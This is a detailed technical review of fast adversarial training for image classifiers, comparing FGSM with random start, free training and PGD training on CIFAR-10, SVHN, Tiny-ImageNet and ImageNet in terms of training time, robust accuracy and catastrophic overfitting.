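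A longer PGD-7 run gives a more cautious estimate of the speedup. With the new techniques and 40 epochs, PGD-7 training took 68.8 minutes, 72 times as fast as the original code, and produced a network about five percentage points more robust than the original. Wong, Rice and Kolter, in *Fast adversarial training using FGSM* (2019), the notes to their released code, recommend the techniques even to people who want to keep using PGD, and point out that they cut its training time from about three and a half days to just over an hour.

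In the longer runs, FGSM-RS took 12.2 minutes for 30 epochs, which made it 5.7 times as fast as the 40-epoch PGD-7 run. But PGD-7 reached 50.7% robust accuracy and FGSM-RS only 46.1%, so part of PGD-7's extra time went toward greater robustness. The factor of 2.8 is a fairer measure of the saving from the single step because it compares the methods at the same robust accuracy, but it applies only to a target of 45%. These experiments give no ratio for a target of 50%, because FGSM-RS did not reach it. Free training took 20.9 minutes for 96 epochs and ended about as robust as FGSM-RS.

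The random start made no measurable difference to these times. Training for 30 epochs with a step size of 8/255 took 12.3 minutes with the random start and 12.4 minutes when the perturbation started at zero.

Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how much time a single attack step saves when the training schedule stays the same. They trained 50-layer networks for 150 epochs with a piecewise learning rate, using either one attack step or seven, both from random starts. They limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, a choice that makes little difference to the amount of computation. The times below are for two V100 GPUs.

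| Dataset | Standard training | One attack step | Seven attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 hours | 2.9 hours | 9.1 hours |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.7 hours | 39.8 hours | 127.5 hours |

Restricted ImageNet is a set of about 258,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into broad classes such as dogs and birds. On both datasets, one-step training was just over three times as fast as seven-step training. The speedup was a little smaller than expected from the gradient count, probably because some work, such as loading images, takes the same time with either attack. One-step training still took more than twice as long as standard training. It came close to standard training only when Goodwin and colleagues ran it on more GPUs. With eight GPUs, it took 1.1 hours on CIFAR-10.

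### ImageNet in three phases

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet using one machine with four RTX 2080 Ti cards. They added two more techniques from the best DAWNBench entries.

One change was to exempt batch normalization layers from weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, which discourages the network from relying on very large ones. Batch normalization rescales the values inside the network to a standard range, then multiplies and shifts them by learned amounts. Without the exemption, weight decay would pull these learned amounts towards zero as well. Wong and colleagues did not test how much this change contributes.

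The other technique, progressive resizing, starts training on small images and moves on to larger ones. Small images need less computation and memory, so the early batches can contain more of them. The network learns coarse features first and is trained on full detail only near the end. Wong and colleagues divided training into three phases and lowered the learning rate by a further factor of ten in the second and third.

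| Phase | Image size | Epochs | Minutes per epoch, single precision | Minutes per epoch, mixed precision | Total hours, mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 pixels | 6 | 22.7 | 20.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 352 pixels | 6 | 66.0 | 53.4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | Whole image | 3 | 114.5 | 95.9 | 4.8 |

The run took 12.14 hours, and the last three epochs took up 40% of that. How much time resizing saved depends on what the run is compared with. If all 15 epochs had taken as long as those in the second phase, the run would have lasted 13.3 hours, so the small images saved only about 9%. With whole images in all 15 epochs, it would have lasted 24 hours.

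Wong and colleagues compare their 12.14 hours with 52.20 hours for free training, a factor of 4.3. The robust accuracies of the two networks were close, but the comparison sets a run in mixed precision against one in single precision. With both in the same precision, the gap is smaller:

| Precision | FGSM-RS | Free training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 14.59 hours | 52.20 hours | 3.6 |
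| Mixed | 12.14 hours | 38.76 hours | 3.2 |

Mixed precision cut training time by 17% for FGSM-RS and 26% for free training. Differences in hardware or software should have little effect on this comparison, because Wong and colleagues ran free training on their own machines and adapted most of their ImageNet code from the public free-training code.

The number of gradient passes explains nearly all of the remaining gap. Free training ran for 92 epochs with one pass each, while FGSM-RS ran for 15 epochs with two passes each, or 30 in total, which is 3.1 times fewer. The average pass took about as long in both methods, because the whole images in the third phase added back most of the time saved by the small images in the first. The advantage of FGSM-RS on ImageNet therefore came mainly from its short schedule. Wong and colleagues did not train with PGD on ImageNet, so their results there do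 not show how much time the single step saves compared with a multi-step attack.

Free training might also have needed fewer passes with the same schedule. Wong and colleagues tested this in an appendix, at a radius of 4/255. They replaced FGSM-RS with free training, repeated each batch three times, and kept all the other techniques. The table gives robust accuracy against PGD-50-10, with both results where they tried two attack step sizes.

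| Method | Epochs | Gradient passes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training, new techniques | 15 | 15 | 22.2% and 22.3% |
| Free training, new techniques | 30 | 30 | 27.1% and 27.8% |
| Free training, original schedule | 92 | 92 | 31.1% |
| FGSM-RS | 15 | 30 | 30.2% |

On ImageNet, free training was two to three percentage points less robust than FGSM-RS with the same amount of computation. Wong and colleagues caution that they had tuned the techniques for FGSM-RS and not for free training, and they think that more epochs might recover the lost robustness or even improve on it. Their caution seems right, because the best peak learning rate for free training on CIFAR-10 was only a fifth of the best one for FGSM-RS, and a schedule that suits one method may not suit the other. The comparison shows that free training is less robust when it uses the FGSM-RS recipe unchanged, but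 tuning might close the gap.

### Which techniques did later ImageNet work keep?

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) needed 128 GPUs for ImageNet because it used 30 PGD steps per batch, which took about 30 times as much computation as standard training. Later projects used far fewer attack steps, but most did not keep the 15-epoch schedule.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, kept the single step from a random start because it was the form of PGD that needed the least computation. They found that it took only about 1.5 times as long as standard training. The number of gradient passes doubles, but the time may not because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels, and a program can save time by not computing those for the weights. They trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90. At two gradient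 passes per epoch, that makes 200 passes, compared with 30 for Wong and colleagues.

Xie and colleagues mainly changed the network, replacing ReLU, a common activation function whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, with functions whose slope changes gradually. This made the gradients more useful to both the attack and the training step. The best replacement raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% at a radius of 4/255, with no extra computation. Keeping ReLU and adding a second attack step doubled the computation for the attack but raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. For their largest network, EfficientNet-L1, they extended training to 200 epochs and added early stopping and weight averaging.

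*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that attacks with only a few steps had become the norm in large-scale adversarial training. With so few steps, the result depends on how close the attack comes to the worst perturbation, which varies with the network and how it is trained. The paper's recipe is for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. It kept these short attacks effective throughout training, and the finished networks were more robust to strong attacks.

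Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, combined a single step with small images. Their method, AdvXL, has a long, cheap stage followed by a short, expensive one. In the default version, the network first trains on images of 112 × 112 pixels with one PGD step, and then on images of 224 × 224 pixels with three. They tested each choice on ImageNet with a medium-sized vision transformer:

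- **Image size.** Using the smaller images in the first stage cut the total computation to a quarter. Robust accuracy against a twenty-step PGD attack fell from 54.5% to 52.5%.
- **Attack steps in the first stage.** One step and three steps both gave 52.5%, but three steps took twice as much computation.
- **Attack steps in the second stage.** Here the single step did worse, with 50.6% compared with 52.5% for three steps.
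- **The second stage itself.** Without it, the network trained on small images reached only 39.3%.

Small images saved much more time in AdvXL than in the 2020 ImageNet run, because AdvXL does most of its training on them. Its first stage lasts 200 epochs on ImageNet, so the savings come from doing less computation per epoch, not from using few epochs. The results also suggest that a weak attack is enough for most of training if a stronger one follows, at least for this kind of network and a radius of 4/255.

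For their two largest networks, Wang and colleagues shrank the first-stage images further, to 84 × 84 pixels, but used two attack steps instead of one. The larger network has about a billion parameters and processed 5.12 billion training samples in that stage. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, 11.4 percentage points above the previous record. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous record holder, and Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have raised this to about 250 times.

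Computation was still a constraint in 2025. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial training on ImageNet as still challenging. *Generalist++* (2025) attributes adversarial training's limited use on large datasets to the amount of computation it needs. The paper uses fast adversarial training as one of two baselines on ImageNet. For its own ImageNet experiments, it reduces the number of PGD steps from ten to three but doubles the number of epochs so that training converges.

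## How robust are the trained models compared with PGD training?

Wong and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that FGSM-RS can be "just as effective" as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS matched the robust accuracy that earlier work had published for PGD training. But when both methods used the same network and the same fast techniques, robust accuracy was almost five percentage points higher with PGD training. Later comparisons mostly found gaps of a similar size, and some found much larger ones.

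### CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255

The table shows the original comparison. Wong and colleagues copied the two published results from earlier papers and averaged their own results over three runs.

| Training method | Test attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 50 steps, 10 starts | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Free training, published | 20 steps, 10 starts | 85.96% | 46.33% |
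| PGD-7, published | 20 steps, 1 start | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Free training, new techniques | 50 steps, 10 starts | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| PGD-7, new techniques | 50 steps, 10 starts | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The first three robust accuracies are within about half a percentage point of each other, which is the basis for the claim that the methods are equally effective. However, Wong and colleagues note in footnotes that the published networks were tested with weaker attacks. Those networks also had different architectures, and the PGD-7 network was much wider. Weaker attacks and wider networks both tend to raise robust accuracy, so these two differences put FGSM-RS at a disadvantage in the comparison.

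The last row is a better test of the single step because its PGD-7 network had the same architecture, optimiser, batch size and peak learning rate as the FGSM-RS network and was tested with the same attack. Apart from the training attack, the main difference was that the PGD-7 network trained for 40 epochs instead of 30. Its robust accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher. Under attack, the FGSM-RS network misclassified about 5,390 of the 10,000 test images, and the PGD-7 network misclassified about 4,930.

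The new PGD-7 run also beat the published one by 4.9 points, despite the narrower network and the stronger test attack, so the published figure understated what PGD training could achieve. One likely reason is robust overfitting, since the original run lasted 205 epochs. The new network also had lower standard accuracy, which adversarial training often trades for robustness.

Wong and colleagues mainly wanted to know how little computation a network needed to reach an accepted level of robustness. In 2019 that level was about 45% on CIFAR-10, and most researchers expected single-step training to score close to zero. FGSM-RS reached 45% in about a third of the time that PGD-7 needed with the same techniques. They also reported PGD-7's 50.69% in the same table as their own method's 46.06%. Their conclusion is right about the 45% target but too strong as a general statement about PGD training.

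With the new techniques, FGSM-RS and free training were almost equally robust, and FGSM-RS was 5.4 points more accurate on unmodified images.

### Exact verification on MNIST

Wong and colleagues expected readers to doubt networks trained against an attack as weak as FGSM. Because a failed attack does not show that a network is safe, they used exact verification on two small MNIST networks. This method determines whether any adversarial example exists within a given radius.

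The method turns the search for an adversarial example into a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of a small network is already linear. The exception is ReLU, which turns an input z into y = max(0, z). If z must lie between a lower limit l < 0 and an upper limit u > 0, a variable a that is either 0 or 1 can describe the ReLU exactly:

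$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge z,\qquad y \le u\,a,\qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A solver then either finds a perturbation in the epsilon-ball that gives a wrong class a higher score than the right one or proves that none exists.

Both networks had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 units. One was trained with FGSM-RS and the other with 40-step PGD, both at a radius of 0.3 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

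| Training method | Standard accuracy | PGD attack, radius 0.1 | Verified, radius 0.1 | PGD attack, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| FGSM-RS | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

At a radius of 0.1, the verified accuracies are practically the same. The difference between the two middle columns is the share of images for which an adversarial example existed but the PGD attack missed it. That share was about 0.7% for FGSM-RS and 1.0% for PGD training. If FGSM-RS's robustness had come from masking gradients, the attack would probably have missed far more.

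The test covers only a third of the radius used in training. At a larger radius, more ReLUs could be either on or off, and each of these adds a yes-or-no choice to the solver's search. Wong and colleagues could not verify either network at 0.3, or networks for larger datasets, in a reasonable time. At 0.3 they relied on the PGD attack, under which FGSM-RS scored 1.1 points lower than PGD training. That gap may be due to chance, since FGSM-RS scores had a standard deviation of 0.75 points in their separate ten-run test on MNIST.

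The verification is the strongest evidence in the paper that single-step training can give real robustness. It gives little information about the size of the gap to PGD training on harder datasets, where even PGD-trained networks fail on about half of the images.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM-RS with free training only. The robust accuracies below are for PGD-50-10.

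| Radius | Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% |
| 2/255 | Free training | 64.37% | 43.28% |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| 4/255 | Free training | 60.42% | 31.08% |

On ImageNet, FGSM-RS trained much faster than free training but produced a somewhat worse classifier. The two methods were about equally robust at a radius of 2/255, and free training was 0.9 points ahead at 4/255. FGSM-RS was also less accurate on unmodified images, by 3.5 points at 2/255 and 5.0 points at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, FGSM-RS was more accurate on unmodified images when both methods used the new techniques.

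Wong and colleagues don't report how much their ImageNet results vary between runs, so the small differences in robust accuracy may be due to chance. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the FGSM-RS training, their networks scored a little over two points lower at both radii. Using ten random starts in the test attack instead of one lowered the scores by at most 0.14 points.

These results cannot show how FGSM-RS compares with PGD training on ImageNet. Later work suggests that extra attack steps help less there than on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 4/255, Xie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each gained less than two points from extra steps. This would make sense because the loss is closer to linear within a smaller radius.

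### A repeat with five runs per method

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with five runs of each method. They used Wong and colleagues' code with small changes, such as a peak learning rate of 0.3 instead of 0.2. They trained both the FGSM-RS and PGD models for 30 epochs, so longer training could not explain any advantage for PGD. They trained in 16-bit arithmetic but tested in 32-bit, because rounding errors in the gradients can weaken an attack and make a network look more robust than it is.

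| Training method | Gradients per batch | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2 | 84.32 ± 0.08% | 45.10 ± 0.56% |
| Free training | 1 | 77.92 ± 0.65% | 45.90 ± 0.98% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 82.15 ± 0.48% | 48.43 ± 0.40% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 81.88 ± 0.37% | 50.04 ± 0.79% |

The gap in robust accuracy between FGSM-RS and PGD-10 was 4.9 points, far more than the variation between runs. Robust accuracy was measured on only 1,000 test images, so the choice of images could easily move a score by one or two points. But Wong and colleagues found a similar gap of 4.6 points in their own runs, and chance is unlikely to explain both.

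FGSM-RS was again more accurate on unmodified images, this time by 2.4 points. A weaker training attack could produce this pattern, because the network trains on somewhat easier images than the radius of 8/255 suggests. Some of the robustness gap may therefore reflect a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unmodified images, though FGSM-RS loses about twice as many points of robustness as it gains in accuracy.

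Most of PGD training's advantage over FGSM-RS came from the second step. PGD-2, which computes one more gradient per batch than FGSM-RS, closed 3.3 points of the gap, and the next eight steps added only 1.6 points.

However, this result depends on the settings. The PGD-2 runs in the table started from the unmodified image and took steps of 4/255. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a random start without changing the step size, robust accuracy fell to 45.06%, no better than FGSM-RS. Doubling the step size to 8/255 brought it back to 48.07%. A random start weakens the attack, and two short steps are apparently too few to make up for it. A difference in these settings might explain why *SORA* reports no advantage for PGD-2 over FGSM-RS on the same network and dataset, with 42.30% and 42.48% respectively under AutoAttack.

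### Do the results survive AutoAttack?

The robust accuracies in the CIFAR-10 tables above all come from PGD attacks. AutoAttack is a more varied test, so it should reveal whether a model only appears robust because PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist.

In the five-run experiment, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of FGSM-RS from 45.10% to 42.80%. This 2.3-point drop is normal for an adversarially trained network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that AutoAttack had lowered many published scores at this radius by two to three points.

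*SORA* reports AutoAttack results for both methods, using the training set-up of Wong and colleagues. FGSM-RS scored 42.48% and PGD-10 training 46.15%, a gap of 3.7 points. Both scores were lower than under a ten-step PGD attack, by 4.7 points for FGSM-RS and 4.5 for PGD-10. Because the drops were similar, the FGSM-RS network's robustness was no more an artifact of weak PGD attacks than the PGD-trained network's. FGSM-RS had higher standard accuracy, 82.61% compared with 79.37%, the same trade-off as in the five-run experiment.

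The PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack. FGSM-RS comes within two points of that with a much narrower network and a few minutes of training. The original claim was close to correct for the PGD networks available in 2019.

### The same radius, different networks

Wong and colleagues used PreActResNet-18 for these CIFAR-10 comparisons, as did Andriushchenko and Flammarion. This variant of ResNet-18 applies normalization and activation before each convolution instead of after it. *SORA* includes several other networks, all with a training radius of 8/255, and FGSM-RS was much less reliable on them. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

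| Dataset | Network | FGSM-RS | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 42.48 ± 0.23% | 46.15 ± 0.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | SENet-18 | 27.49 ± 19.44% | 46.42 ± 0.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 14.15 ± 20.01% | 46.46 ± 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 0.00% | 47.17 ± 0.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 0.00% | 22.88 ± 0.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 22.93 ± 0.19% |

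CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, so all methods score lower on it.

The averages with large standard deviations do not describe a typical network. The ResNet-18 figures exactly match three runs in which one reached about 42% and the other two collapsed to zero, and the SENet-18 figures fit two successful runs and one collapse. Successful FGSM-RS runs were about as robust as those on PreActResNet-18, while failed runs had no robustness. PGD-10 training varied by less than one point on every network in the table.

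Results on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, were equally mixed. FGSM-RS scored 14.95% on PreActResNet-18, about the same as PGD-2 training's 14.79%, but it scored 0% on ResNet-18.

These failures matter more for the comparison with PGD than the gap of four or five points. The two kinds of ResNet-18 differ so little that a user would have no obvious reason to expect FGSM-RS to work on one and collapse on the other. The 2020 results were reproducible, but they came from a network on which the method happened to work.

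### The FastAT Benchmark

By 2026, researchers had tested dozens of fast training methods, but with different networks, schedules and amounts of data. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to compare the methods under equal conditions. They rewrote all of them in a single codebase and allowed no extra training data. With each method, they trained models for 100 epochs at a training radius of 8/255, using three random seeds. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet.

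The benchmark adds two techniques that the 2020 recipe did not have. Label smoothing asks the network to put some of its confidence on the wrong classes instead of all of it on the right one. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and updates it after every batch:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

Here w stands for the weights that training is adjusting. The average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10.

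Pan and Yao also set aside some of the training images and measured robust accuracy on them during training. They kept the version of the network with the highest score, even if it was not the last one. The results below are for AutoAttack and include zero-start FGSM training for comparison.

| Dataset | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
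| CIFAR-10 | Zero-start FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |
| CIFAR-100 | Zero-start FGSM | 39.50% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 2,072 s |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-RS | 49.00% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 2,066 s |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 59.11% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 6,724 s |
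| CIFAR-100 | PGD with weight averaging | 57.62% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 7,015 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Zero-start FGSM | 39.99% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 8,109 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM-RS | 43.91% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 51.37% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 28,575 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD with weight averaging | 48.07% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 s |

FGSM-RS comes close to plain PGD training on all three datasets, but the fair comparison is with PGD training that uses weight averaging, as FGSM-RS did. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. Their memory figures suggest that the plain version did not use averaging. On CIFAR-10 it used 1.30 GB, while FGSM-RS and averaged PGD both used 1.39 GB, and a second copy of the weights would need some extra memory.

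FGSM-RS was 7.4 points less robust than averaged PGD on CIFAR-10, 5.5 points less on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 points less on Tiny-ImageNet, but it trained about three and a half times as fast. On unmodified images, it was four to nine points less accurate than averaged PGD, so it no longer had an advantage there.

The ranking also depends on the test attack. Under a fifty-step PGD attack, FGSM-RS scored slightly higher than plain PGD training on all three datasets, with 48.27% against 46.31% on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, plain PGD training scored higher on all three, though by only 0.02 points on CIFAR-100.

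Unstable runs probably account for part of the gap on CIFAR-10. The three seeds averaged 43.09% with a standard deviation of 5.33, which would fit two runs near 46% and one near 37%, about the level of zero-start training. If so, the successful FGSM-RS runs were only about four points behind averaged PGD, much as in the earlier comparisons. Pan and Yao also interpret the large spread as a sign of catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the random seed.

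No FGSM-RS average in the benchmark is close to zero, even on the ResNet-18 networks where *SORA* reports collapses. This is probably because of how the benchmark picks its final network. If robustness collapses at epoch 40, the benchmark can still use a version from before the collapse. This explains how zero-start training could score 37.28% on CIFAR-10. It may also explain the low standard accuracy of FGSM-RS, since a network from early in training has learned less.

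Weight averaging gives further protection. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a zero-start network under the benchmark's rules and saved the ordinary and averaged weights every 100 batches. Between two saves, the ordinary weights' accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while the averaged weights' accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. A sudden change in the weights enters the average only gradually. In the benchmark's published records, Pan found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the ordinary weights collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed in only four of them, between 6 and 24 epochs later.

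The original FGSM-RS recipe used the final weights and had neither of these protections. The benchmark scores therefore show what the method can achieve with careful monitoring, and even then it scores lower than PGD training with weight averaging.

Newer single-step methods have largely closed the gap. The three best in the benchmark, NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI, scored between 49.9% and 50.1% on CIFAR-10 and took less than half as long as averaged PGD. A later method from Pan reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, level with averaged PGD on the first dataset and slightly ahead on the other two. These averages come from only three or four runs each.

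## What happens when the step size or the perturbation radius grows?

For CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues recommend a step size of 10/255 and a radius of 8/255, which are close to the largest values at which FGSM-RS works. Raising the step size to 12/255 or the radius to 10/255, a change of two brightness levels out of 256, makes training collapse, and robust accuracy falls from about 45% to zero.

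### Longer steps at the same radius

Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255. They kept the radius at 8/255, trained each network for 30 epochs and used three random seeds for each step size.

Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255. A step of 1/255 hardly changes a random start that may be up to 8/255 from the original value, so the network trains on nearly pure noise. De Jorge and colleagues found that noise alone gives no significant robustness against larger attacks. Longer steps make the attack stronger. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) found that, on an already robust network, the loss under the FGSM-RS attack approached the loss under a ten-step PGD attack as the step size increased.

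The gains from larger step sizes stop abruptly. Robust accuracy was 46.06% at a step size of 10/255, but every step size above 11/255 ended at 0%. These figures are averages over three runs, so 0% means all three collapsed, and one unlucky seed cannot explain the result.

Standard accuracy does not reliably show whether a network has collapsed. It rose from 83.81% at a step size of 10/255 to 86.05% at 16/255, so anyone who tested only on unmodified images would think the longer step had improved the network. In other experiments, collapsed networks had lower standard accuracy than robust ones.

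Wong and colleagues suggest that a long step makes the network overfit to the boundary of the epsilon-ball. Under the linear approximation, raising the step size from 10/255 to 12/255 increases the share of pixel values that end on the boundary from 62.5% to 75%, but it increases the average displacement in the gradient's direction only from 6.9/255 to 7.5/255.

An experiment without clipping casts doubt on this explanation. N-FGSM, from de Jorge and colleagues, adds random noise and takes a gradient step but never clips the result, so pixel values do not pile up at the edge of the ball. At a radius of 8/255, with noise of up to 8/255 in either direction, robust accuracy was 49.68% with a step of 10/255 and zero with a step of 12/255. Training with clipping failed at about the same step size.

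Doubling the noise range allowed longer steps without a collapse, so the longest safe step depends on how widely the starting points are spread as well as on the perturbation radius. FGSM-RS cannot widen the spread in this way because its random start has to stay inside the epsilon-ball.

### Larger radii

Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied the radius instead. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at radii from 1/255 to 16/255, with five seeds for each, and attacked each network at the radius it was trained with. The step size for FGSM-RS was always the recommended 1.25 times the radius.

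At perturbation radii up to 6/255, all the training methods were about equally robust, including zero-start FGSM. With a random start, FGSM training worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. On this network and schedule, the random start therefore prevented failure only at radii of about 7/255 to 9/255. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 research, 8/255, is in the middle of that range. The random start would have looked unnecessary if the usual radius were 4/255, and useless if it were 12/255.

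Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained on SVHN, a dataset of small images of house numbers taken from street photographs. They trained for 15 epochs and increased the radius gradually over the first five, because otherwise some networks learned to give the same answer for every image. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
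|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-start FGSM | 0.00% | 0.04 ± 0.05% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Free training | 0.00% | 43.16 ± 12.3% | 18.50% |
| PGD-2 | 9.92 ± 14.00% | 47.28 ± 0.26% | 14.30 ± 13.34% |
| PGD-10 | 33.24 ± 0.52% | 52.08 ± 0.49% | 38.32 ± 0.38% |

FGSM-RS had already failed on SVHN at 8/255, the radius at which it works on CIFAR-10. The collapsed SVHN networks classified 95.38% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 91.92% for the PGD-10 networks. A radius that is safe on one dataset may therefore be unsafe on another, even when both have ten classes and images of the same size.

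Free training and PGD-2 tolerated somewhat larger radii but also broke down. The large standard deviations for PGD-2 suggest that some runs collapsed and others did not. At 12/255, all five networks from free training gave the same answer for every image, so their 18.50% score reflects how often that answer was correct rather than real robustness. Only PGD-10 worked in all three settings.

Single-step adversarial training can still work at large radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty to zero-start FGSM training that keeps the gradient pointing in a similar direction throughout the epsilon-ball. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from zero to 28.88%, less than five points below PGD-10 training, but took about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

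The boundary alone also does not easily explain the radius experiment. With the step size fixed at 1.25 times the radius, the expected share of pixel values on the boundary is 62.5% at every radius, yet training worked at 9/255 and failed at 10/255. No single threshold on the absolute size of the perturbation fits the results either. The average displacement is about 7.7/255 at a radius of 9/255, where training worked, but only 7.5/255 at a radius of 8/255 with a step of 12/255, where it failed. These figures assume a linear loss, and the two groups used different peak learning rates, which may have shifted the limits slightly.

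The network matters as well. Huang and colleagues ran the released FGSM-RS code for 30 epochs with a ResNet-18 and the much wider WideResNet-28-10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack; a dash marks a radius they did not report.

| Dataset | Network | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | – | 42.95% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | – | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
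| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 36.35% | 19.73% | 0.00% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 39.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |

On CIFAR-100, the wider network was more robust than the smaller one at 4/255 but had collapsed by 8/255, where the smaller one still worked. PGD-10 training did not collapse in any of these settings. The smaller network may also be close to collapsing at 8/255, since FGSM-RS collapsed in that setting in the *SORA* tests.

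These failures do not require a cyclic learning rate. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a piecewise learning rate, and FGSM-RS still collapsed when either the radius or the step size was large. Because their runs were also much longer, the results do not show whether the limits are the same under both schedules.

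Training with FGSM-RS at a larger radius than that of the expected attack, to gain a margin of safety, can make a network less robust. De Jorge and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at different radii and attacked them at 8/255. Training at 8/255 gave 46.08% robust accuracy, and training at 12/255 gave zero.

### Repeating the ImageNet experiment

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues used radii of 2/255 and 4/255, much smaller than the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and did not try zero-start FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried it with the same schedule and network, and added a radius of 6/255.

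| Radius | Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Zero-start FGSM | 61.7% | 42.1% |
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 59.3% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | Zero-start FGSM | 56.9% | 30.6% |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.3% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | Zero-start FGSM | 51.5% | 20.6% |
| 6/255 | FGSM-RS | 36.6% | 0.1% |

At the two original radii, zero-start FGSM did slightly better than FGSM-RS on both measures. Wong and colleagues therefore did not need a random start to train their robust ImageNet classifier in 12 hours. The result shows that single-step training can work on a large dataset at small radii, but not that the random start helps.

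At 6/255, the random start seemed to do harm. FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs, during the first training phase, which uses small images, while zero-start FGSM did not collapse. The opposite happened on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that they could not repeat the ImageNet runs with different seeds, so the result may be due to chance.

De Jorge and colleagues later trained with both methods at the same three radii and found the reverse at 6/255, which makes it more likely that the earlier difference was due to chance. The table compares robust accuracy in the 2020 and 2022 experiments.

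| Radius | Zero start, 2020 | Random start, 2020 | Zero start, 2022 | Random start, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | 38.21% | 36.86% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | 25.86% | 25.12% |
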